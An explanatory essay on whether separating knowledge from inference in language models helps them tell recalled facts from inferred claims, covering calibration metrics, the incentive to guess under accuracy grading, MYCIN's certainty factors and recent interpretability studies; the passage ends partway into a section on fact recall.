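# Separating knowledge from inference in language models: can it help them tell recalled facts from probable claims?

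## Recalled facts, inferred claims and calibrated confidence

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, having learned from a vast collection of writing which pieces tend to follow which. People use these models both to look up recorded facts and to draw new conclusions. The models present both in the same fluent prose, usually with no warning when they are wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

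One proposed solution is to separate knowledge from inference. Designers of expert systems in the 1970s kept stored rules apart from the program that applied them. Several research groups now want something similar for language models, with a knowledge module that stores and supplies facts and an inference module that combines them into conclusions, ideally with a probability attached. It isn't obvious that this helps, because a system can store its facts separately and still have no measure of how far to trust them.

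Suppose a model writes of a suspension bridge, "The bridge opened in 1962. It will probably need new cables before 2040." The model recalls the opening year as a stored fact. It infers the claim about the cables, which no document states, from evidence such as the bridge's age and the usual life of cables.

### One procedure for both sentences

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

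$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

After "The bridge opened in", the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "1962" and spread the rest over other continuations. After "It will probably need new cables before", it again spreads probability over years and outputs one. Nothing in the procedure records that the first year came from texts about the bridge and the second from a guess about how long steel cables last. Even "probably" is only a token that often appears in sentences about the future. If the training text had never mentioned the bridge, the model would still have continued "opened in" with something, and the sentence would have looked the same.

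Token probabilities don't reliably show readers which claims a model is unsure of, because they mix two kinds of uncertainty. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) call uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from the openness of language aleatoric. If a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, with 5% on "Finland", the low probability reflects ignorance and is a useful warning, since the lake is in Sweden. If it writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", with 5% on "lakes", the probability is low only because "landscapes" or "cities" would have done as well. A low probability on "1962" could mean doubt about the year, or it could mean that the sentence might have continued "in heavy rain".

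A model's internal activity does reflect the difference. Ahdritz and colleagues trained small classifiers on this activity, and the classifiers were good at distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty, even on types of text they had not seen. On realistic text, however, they missed too many cases to work as a practical detector.

### Where a claim comes from and how likely it is

Provenance is where a claim came from, which may be memory, a named source or a chain of inference. Confidence is the probability that a system assigns, openly or internally, to the claim being true. Provenance doesn't determine confidence, since a system can assign a low probability to a recalled claim and a high probability to an inferred one.

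| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "The bridge opened in 1962." Hundreds of texts give the year. | "The mayor cut the ribbon at noon." One old newspaper notice gave the time. |
| Inferred | "The bridge was over fifty years old in 2020." This follows by subtraction. | "It will probably need new cables before 2040." This depends on traffic, weather and upkeep. |

The inference about the bridge's age is more likely to be correct than the recalled opening year it is based on, because it would still hold if the bridge had opened in 1961 or 1965. A system that marked every recalled sentence "certain" and every inferred one "uncertain" would mislead its users in half of the cases in the table.

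Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, similarly distinguish the question of when to believe an output from the question of what evidence supports it. A confidence score can help only with the first. *Knowledization* (2026), a preprint, selected 1,200 of 6,000 records on confidence alone, then checked them for supporting observations and sound structure. Only 477 passed. The preprint set its own pass marks, so I would put little weight on the exact share, but the confidence score plainly lacked the source information that separated these claims.

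Some human languages build provenance into the grammar. Turkish is one of them, and *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) argues that many failures of language models are at bottom failures to represent where a claim came from, whether from the user's input, a retrieved document, the model's weights, an inference or nothing at all. Labels alone may not cure this. According to the survey of earlier work in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Turkish speakers in a task built on these verb endings responded steadily to the credibility of the source, while the effect in language models was unstable and often ran backwards. The same survey cites a large test in which models told reliable sources from unreliable ones at close to chance, and leaned about twice as heavily on a source's popularity as on its reliability. An inference module built from such a model could receive a perfectly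 accurate source label and misuse it. (And a source can be wrong, so "the city's website gives 1962" and "the bridge opened in 1962" are separate claims.)

### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Calibration describes a set of claims rather than any single one. Measuring it requires a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer.

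According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the confidence score can come from token probabilities, confidence that the model states in words ("I am 80% sure"), or behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree for the same model, and users normally see only the text, so a study has to specify which it measured.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence to every answer, and gets 70 right. Its calibration gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with varied confidence. It sorts the answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

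$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All 100 answers fall into one bin here, so the ECE is 0.20. The ECE can change with the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

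At 90% confidence, each of the 70 right answers has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 30 wrong ones has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81. The average is 0.25. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) notes that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything also scores 0.25. So although the model is right 70% of the time, its overconfidence makes its score no better than that forecaster's.

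Suppose the model instead assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Its ECE drops to zero and its Brier score improves to 0.21, but a user still cannot tell which 30 answers to distrust. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Three ways of expressing confidence in the same 100 answers compare as follows.

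| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 answers | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

*CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because confidence can be right on average but useless for spotting failures. AUROC, however, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model that inflates all of them can become badly overconfident and still keep its AUROC of 0.74.

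A model that can sort its answers can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". If the model in the last row of the table withholds its 50% answers, its errors fall from 30 to 5, but it also loses 25 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is.

Developers seldom publish these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey, and name the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

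### Why grading rewards guessing

The best-known account of why models answer when they should abstain is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. One part of the argument is about pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and the other is about tests.

Pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by using the language model as a classifier that labels a statement true whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. If the classifier confuses true birthdays with false ones, the model must also assign probability to false birthdays when it generates text. Up to correction terms, the rate of false output is at least twice the classifier's error rate.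 In a simplified setting of arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. On this account, the model should be more reliable about the bridge's opening year than about the hour of the ribbon-cutting.

The bound applies to a pretrained model whose probabilities track its training text, and later training can stop them from doing so. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it combined a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system separates knowledge from inference on a small scale. But it avoids errors by abstaining on nearly everything, so it is little evidence of whether a broader system could avoid them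 too.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns 0. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

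*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, shows how ranking models by accuracy can reward guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to guess whenever unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower score in the first test had come from declining more questions. It still declined too few in that test, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

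Their remedy is to write the scoring rule into the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 text prints 2 at this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.) Go back to the model with 50 answers at 90% and 50 at 50%. By plain accuracy it does best to answer everything, for 70 points against 45. With errors at 3 points, answering everything earns 70 − 90 = −20, and answering only the confident half earns 45 − 15 = 30.

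Kalai and colleagues tried such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Stating a penalty of 1 point in the prompt raised all four models' scores under that penalty; GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 per question. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but with the rule stated, it improved every model's score at every penalty.

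This is good evidence that the scoring rule decides which techniques look worthwhile. It is weaker evidence for the larger hope, because the experiment involved no training under the new rule and covered only one benchmark. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Separating knowledge from inference does not remove the incentive to guess. The 2025 paper notes that when a model's search tool finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. Developers can train a model to state its confidence, but giving it a separate store of facts does not replace that training.

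### How a split can cause overconfidence

A split can even add a problem of its own. Suppose the knowledge module supplies the year 1962 and other details of the bridge, and these facts are right with probability 0.9. If they are right, the bridge will need new cables before 2040 with probability 0.8. If they are wrong, the probability is 0.3. Write $F$ for "the facts are right" and $C$ for the conclusion about the cables. The answer deserves

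$$P(C) = P(F)\,P(C\mid F) + P(\text{not }F)\,P(C\mid \text{not }F) = 0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.3 = 0.75$$

If the knowledge module passes on its facts as plain text, the inference module doesn't receive the 0.9. It treats the facts as certain and outputs 0.8, which is overconfident even if every step of its reasoning is sound.

The excess of 0.05 is the probability that the facts are wrong (0.1) times the difference they make to the conclusion's probability (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5). The excess therefore grows as the facts become less reliable. If the facts are right only 60% of the time, the conclusion's probability is 0.60, but the system still reports 0.8. If the conclusion is just as likely without the facts, there is no excess.

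Longer chains make the error worse. Suppose another stage predicts that the city will close the bridge for repairs, with probability 0.8 if the cables need replacing and 0.3 if they don't. The correct figure is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. If the stage receives "the bridge needs new cables" as a settled fact, it reports 0.8 again, and the excess grows from 0.05 to 0.125. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that in systems that chain several models together, one component's overconfident mistakes pass straight into the next step.

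*Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, by Qiu, Luu and Stocker, describes a similar tendency in people to commit to one interpretation of the evidence instead of carrying the alternatives forward, and connects it with several biases in perception and thought. An undivided language model also has this problem, because once it has written "1962", it predicts every later token with that year in its context.

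The opposite mistake is to multiply by 0.9 but leave out the case in which the facts are wrong. This gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.03 too low. Over the longer chain, it gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 instead of the correct 0.675. The essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how people can make almost anything look improbable by breaking it into enough stages.

So along with the fact, a knowledge module has to give the inference module a confidence (the 0.9) and some information about what else might be true, since the 0.3 depends on whether the likely alternative to 1962 is 1926 or 1992. The 0.9 must also be calibrated. If facts marked 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, the error will carry into the conclusion even though the formula is correct.

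### Three questions for any split design

Separating knowledge from inference can mean storing knowledge in a file of rules outside the program, a lookup table inside the network or a database beside it, or it can mean only labeling each sentence of the output. If many facts remain in the weights of the inference module, it can still recall them without any indication that it is doing so.

A system may assign a probability to the stored fact, the conclusion, the next token or nothing. If it scores only its conclusions, it can still report 0.8 when it should report 0.75. Users have to guess how likely the conclusion about the cables is when the system scores only its facts.

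The most useful figures for judging a system are how many confident errors it made, meaning false claims given with high confidence or without any sign of doubt, and how many questions it declined in order to keep that number down. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a system makes fewer confident errors, because a model can gain accuracy by guessing more. Calibration error isn't enough on its own either. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly but attaches 0% confidence to each answer, and so has a calibration error of zero.

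## MYCIN: a rule base, an inference engine and certainty factors

MYCIN, a medical program that Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, was the first thorough test of separating knowledge from inference. It advised physicians on which organisms might be causing a blood infection or meningitis and which drugs to give. Physicians often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with incomplete evidence.

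*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, divides an expert system like MYCIN into two main parts. The knowledge base held if-then rules, about 500 in the last version, which the team had obtained from specialists in infectious disease. The inference engine was a general procedure for applying the rules in the knowledge base to the facts about a patient. The engine had no medical knowledge of its own, so MYCIN could not suggest a disease that no rule mentioned. The team later removed the medical rules and reused the engine for other subjects under the name EMYCIN.

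### From a question to a conclusion

Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, gives an example of a rule. If an organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory dye), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is streptococcus.

The engine works backwards from a question, here the identity of the organism. It collects every rule that concludes something about identity and checks each rule's conditions in turn. If the patient's data don't settle a condition, the engine searches for other rules that could, or prompts the physician, who can attach a degree of certainty to the answer. If the physician is certain of the dye result and the round shape but only 0.8 sure of the chains, the engine takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's strength, 0.7. It then stores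 "streptococcus" with a certainty factor of 0.56, alongside any other candidate organisms. If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, the engine would have treated it as unknown and dropped the rule.

MYCIN therefore carried doubt about a fact into the conclusion, which a system that passes facts on as plain text cannot do. Multiplying by 0.8 ignores the case in which the organism does not grow in chains. That would be a mistake with probabilities, but a certainty factor of 0 means "no evidence either way" rather than "false", so doubt about a fact only moves the conclusion's certainty factor closer to 0.

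Because MYCIN stored its rules as data, it could display the rule that had led to a question or list the rules behind a conclusion. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argue that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its advice. A physician could trace any MYCIN conclusion back through named rules to the answers given at the start, which is more information about a conclusion's source than a language model's prose provides.

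MYCIN could trace a conclusion back to its rules, but it could not explain why the rules held. For example, one rule was against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, but it did not include the reason, that the drug discolours growing teeth. William Clancey, a member of the team, uses this example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* to argue that such supporting knowledge has to be explicit if people are to understand and modify the system.

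### What a certainty factor measures

A certainty factor runs from −1 to 1. Shortliffe and Buchanan defined it through probabilities. Let $P(h)$ be the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence (its prior) and $P(h\mid e)$ its probability afterwards. For evidence that supports the hypothesis,

$$\mathrm{CF}(h,e) = \frac{P(h\mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

and for evidence against it, the denominator is $P(h)$ instead. If the evidence raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.85, it closes 0.35 of the 0.5 that separated the hypothesis from certainty, and the certainty factor is 0.7.

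If the prior is 0.01, a certainty factor of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.703, so the two numbers are nearly equal for rare hypotheses. The designers used this to defend leaving out priors, since each of the many possible organisms has a low prior. But *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, concedes that MYCIN applied the same arithmetic to yes-or-no questions, where one answer must have a prior of at least 0.5.

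MYCIN's developers did not use ordinary probabilities, partly because an expert who gave the streptococcus rule a strength of 0.7 would not accept that the same findings were evidence of strength 0.3 against streptococcus. According to David Heckerman's survey *The Certainty-Factor Model*, many AI researchers of the time also had concerns about Bayesian probability, in which evidence updates a prior. A sounder method would have required experts to estimate at least two numbers per rule, and some of the team preferred one.

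When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors $X$ and $Y$, the engine combines them as

$$X + Y(1 - X)$$

Certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. The original program totaled the support and the opposition separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold below which the engine ignored a hypothesis. Around 1977 the team began dividing the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which leaves the hypothesis in this example at about 0.99.

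The numbers in the rules did not all measure the same thing, either. A few came from published statistics, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes most as a mixture of probability and cost-benefit judgment. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, an often deadly bacterium that resists most common antibiotics, so that the program would not overlook it. Other factors expressed the rule writer's doubt about the rule. A physician couldn't tell from the number alone whether it reflected how likely an infection was or how dangerous.

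The certainty factors also depended on the inference engine. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, had to adjust their factors until his scale worked with the engine's 0.2 threshold and combining rule. In a 1976 exchange of messages, his colleague Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system's performance. Yu replied that his fixed scale made this easier than before. A newcomer still had to learn that scale to write rules.

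### Tests of the advice and of the numbers

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. The program, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

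| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
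| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. These scores are good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as specialists in a narrow field. They don't show that it was better than the specialists, because it scored only two ratings out of 80 above the highest-rated faculty member, and ten cases are few, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

The study did not test whether organisms with higher certainty factors were present more often, because the judges rated prescriptions. MYCIN came closest to a confident error in the three cases where it failed to win a majority of the judges. Each time it recommended penicillin alone, while at least half of the judges wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. Penicillin would have covered the actual organism in all three cases, so these were disagreements about caution rather than wrong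 treatments. The study also didn't include a version of MYCIN that combined its rules and inference engine, so it can't show whether separating them reduced errors.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered. Using the same ten cases, they rounded the factors in the rules from a 1,000-step scale to coarser and coarser ones. With two steps, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1.

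| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

Even the crudest scale left the treatment unchanged in seven cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. The chains of inference were short, many conditions were certain, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the engine rarely had to combine many certainty factors. One drug also covers many organisms, so the list of likely organisms could change without changing the prescription. MYCIN's good advice is therefore weak evidence that its certainty factors were right. The book itself says that in a task requiring a single best diagnosis, there would be reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was the best.

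### When the combining rule is valid

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the rule for combining them.

If an organism has a prior probability of 0.1 and two findings support it with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4, then by the definition the first finding alone raises the probability to 0.64 and the second alone raises it to 0.46. If the findings are independent of each other, both among patients who have the organism and among those who don't, the probability after both findings is 0.93, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.92. The combining rule gives 0.76. With a prior of 0.5, the correct factor is 0.81, but the combining rule still gives 0.76.

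For the rule to agree with the definition, the findings would also have to be independent across all patients together:

$$P(e_1 \,\&\, e_2) = P(e_1)\,P(e_2)$$

Two signs of the same infection normally fail this condition, because infected patients tend to show both. Shortliffe listed the assumption in an internal memo as early as January 1976 and suspected that some of the rules violated it. That same year, Barclay Adams published a formal analysis of the model's assumptions, which the 1984 book reprints as *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976). The team considered a version with priors but never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program was performing well.

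Heckerman's remedy was to keep the combining rule and change the definition. The new certainty factor depends on the likelihood ratio, $\lambda = P(e\mid h)/P(e\mid \text{not }h)$, which is how many times more often the finding occurs with the organism than without it. Many definitions of this kind are possible. A simple one for supporting evidence is

$$\mathrm{CF} = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

A factor of 0.6 now means a ratio of 2.5, and 0.4 means a ratio of 1.67. Ratios for independent findings multiply, so the combined ratio is 4.17, which converts back to a factor of 1 − 1/4.17 = 0.76. This matches the result of the combining rule, which is now exact for independent findings.

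But 0.76 has become a measure of how strongly the evidence favours the organism, and turning it into a probability requires a prior probability. A prior of 10% rises to 32%, and a prior of 50% rises to 81%. There is no reason to expect certainty factors to be calibrated.

The findings must still be independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. A 1976 memo by Clancey gives an example where they aren't, using rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain with strength 0.1, a cloudy sky also supports it with 0.1, and summer counts against it with −0.9. When all three hold, MYCIN's arithmetic gave −0.71, which means a dry day is nearly certain. Clancey's own judgment was +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence of rain in summer, when both are unusual. The revised rule of 1977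 would have done worse, giving −0.88. Clancey concluded that the three conditions belonged together in one rule.

### Two pieces of evidence from one source

The umbrella rules gave too little weight to a telling combination of evidence, but the engine also gives too much weight to evidence that shares a source. Suppose a laboratory report supports an organism with a factor of 0.6. A second rule, also of strength 0.6, applies to a note in the patient's chart that a physician copied from the report. The correct factor is still 0.6, but the engine computes 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and a second copied note would raise it to 0.94. With a prior of 0.5 and Heckerman's interpretation of the factors, the probability rises from 71% to 86% and then to 94%, although the copied notes add no new evidence.

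MYCIN's own rule format could produce a similar effect. A rule could not begin with a list of alternatives, so the team split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. If all three conditions are certain and each rule has a strength of 0.5, the engine gives D a certainty of 0.875. A single rule listing all three conditions as alternatives would give it 0.5. If A, B and C are three signs of the same underlying fact, the expert may well have meant the lower figure.

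In his thesis, Shortliffe told rule writers to group dependent evidence into one rule and to check each new rule against the existing ones. They therefore had to foresee every combination of rules that might apply to the same patient. A physician who afterwards saw both rules listed in MYCIN's explanation might recognize the chart note as a copy, but the engine's arithmetic did not account for the copying.

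Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommend using belief networks, which overcome many of these limitations. A belief network is a diagram of possible facts. Arrows show which facts depend directly on which others, and a table for each fact gives its probability for every state of the facts it depends on. In the example, an arrow would run from the organism to the laboratory report and another from the report to the chart note. Once the report is known, the note doesn't change the probability of the organism.

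Belief networks largely replaced certainty factors in research on expert systems, partly because they handle dependent evidence better. They keep knowledge and inference as separate as MYCIN did, with a general algorithm that works on any network. But their knowledge base must contain priors and dependencies that MYCIN's experts never had to supply. If nobody building the network knows that the physician copied the note, the arrow for that dependency will be missing and the network will also count the report twice.

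## How ordinary language models recall and infer

MYCIN kept its rules in a separate file, but an ordinary language model uses one large set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, both to recall the year a bridge opened and to estimate when its cables will wear out. Training could still have divided recall and inference between different parts of the weights without anyone designing it, in which case engineers might only have to make that division explicit. But if recall and inference depend on each other, separating them could make both worse.

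A language model may output 1962 as a bridge's opening year because it saw the year in training, or because many bridges of that type opened in the 1960s. A database would return the year only if it had been stored there. Researchers often describe a model's weights as a knowledge base that users query in plain language, but *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021) objected that language models cannot separate facts from correlations.

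### A signal for familiar names

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and later layers build on those numbers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked in these numbers for a sign of whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

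Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for details of each. For each model, they labeled an entity known if the model got at least two details right and unknown if it got every detail wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. For example, "LeBron James" and the film *12 Angry Men* activated the best "known" feature, while the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film *20 Angry Men* activated the best "unknown" one. The researchers found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

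To test whether the features affect behaviour, they changed the features' strength while the chat version of the smaller Gemma answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer, as it did for a question about Wilson Brown that the unaltered model had declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

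The features seem to work through attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Certain heads carry details about an entity from its name to the position where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" feature made them attend to it more.

So these models have a rough check, before recall, on whether there is anything to recall. But the check depends on whether the model recognizes the name, not on whether it knows the particular fact. A model could recognize the bridge without knowing when the mayor cut the ribbon, and the "known" feature would still push it towards answering. The experiment's labels allow for this, since an entity counted as "known" if the model got two details right, even if it got others wrong.

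The signal also had little effect on the smaller model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and changing the features shifted the answer only a little. In an earlier Gemma chat model, a separate feature active just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for chance. Other methods of reading confidence from a model use the same kind of internal evidence.

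### Memorized text and reasoning in the weights

The weights also show a partial division. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and measured which abilities got worse.

The method relies on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model has memorized a passage word for word, changing its weights slightly in certain directions makes its loss on that passage rise steeply. The loss is said to have high curvature in those directions. Each memorized passage has its own sensitive directions, so their curvature nearly vanishes when averaged over a lot of text, while directions that many passages share stay curved. Removing the directions that are flattest on average should therefore remove memorized passages and leave general abilities intact.

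Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix $W$ into simple pieces, each of which reads one input direction $v_j$ and writes to one output direction $u_i$:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$$

They gave each piece a curvature score $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ is the average squared activity along the input direction and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared sensitivity of the loss along the output direction. In three late layers, they kept the highest-scoring pieces until they made up 60% of the total score, and set the rest to zero. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance.

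| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The second and third rows give the best evidence of a division between recall and inference. The edit made the model worse at answering trivia questions from memory, but it barely affected the model's ability to answer from a supplied page. Logical reasoning sometimes improved.

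Arithmetic is an exception. Adding numbers is inference by any ordinary definition, but the edit harmed it more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160 sheep for three cities, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that exact calculation depends on narrow directions in the weights that few other tasks use.

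The edit also affected some kinds of fact much more than others. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78%. The edit seems to have separated widely used parts of the weights from rarely used ones, a distinction that overlaps with the one between inference and recall but isn't the same. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

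### One fact, several encodings

Even if engineers could isolate the weights that hold facts, they might not find one entry per fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether models store a fact independently of the task it is used for. If a model did, it would use the same entry for the bridge's opening year in a quiz and in a summary, and no weights would matter for that fact in one task but not the other.

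The evidence went against the idea that different tasks draw on one shared store of facts. A model that had learned a fact for one task often had not learned it for another, and analysis of the weights also pointed to separate encodings of the same fact for different tasks. An engineer who corrects a year in a model's quiz answers may therefore leave the old year in its summaries. Testing in one format also shows only part of what the model has stored.

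MYCIN's maintainers could change a rule once, and the engine would use the new version everywhere. It would be difficult to add provenance to model weights that can't be updated this way. For example, a model might give two contradictory answers about the same bridge, and the label "from memory" could be accurate for both.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get facts wrong because they never stored them. It evaluated 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

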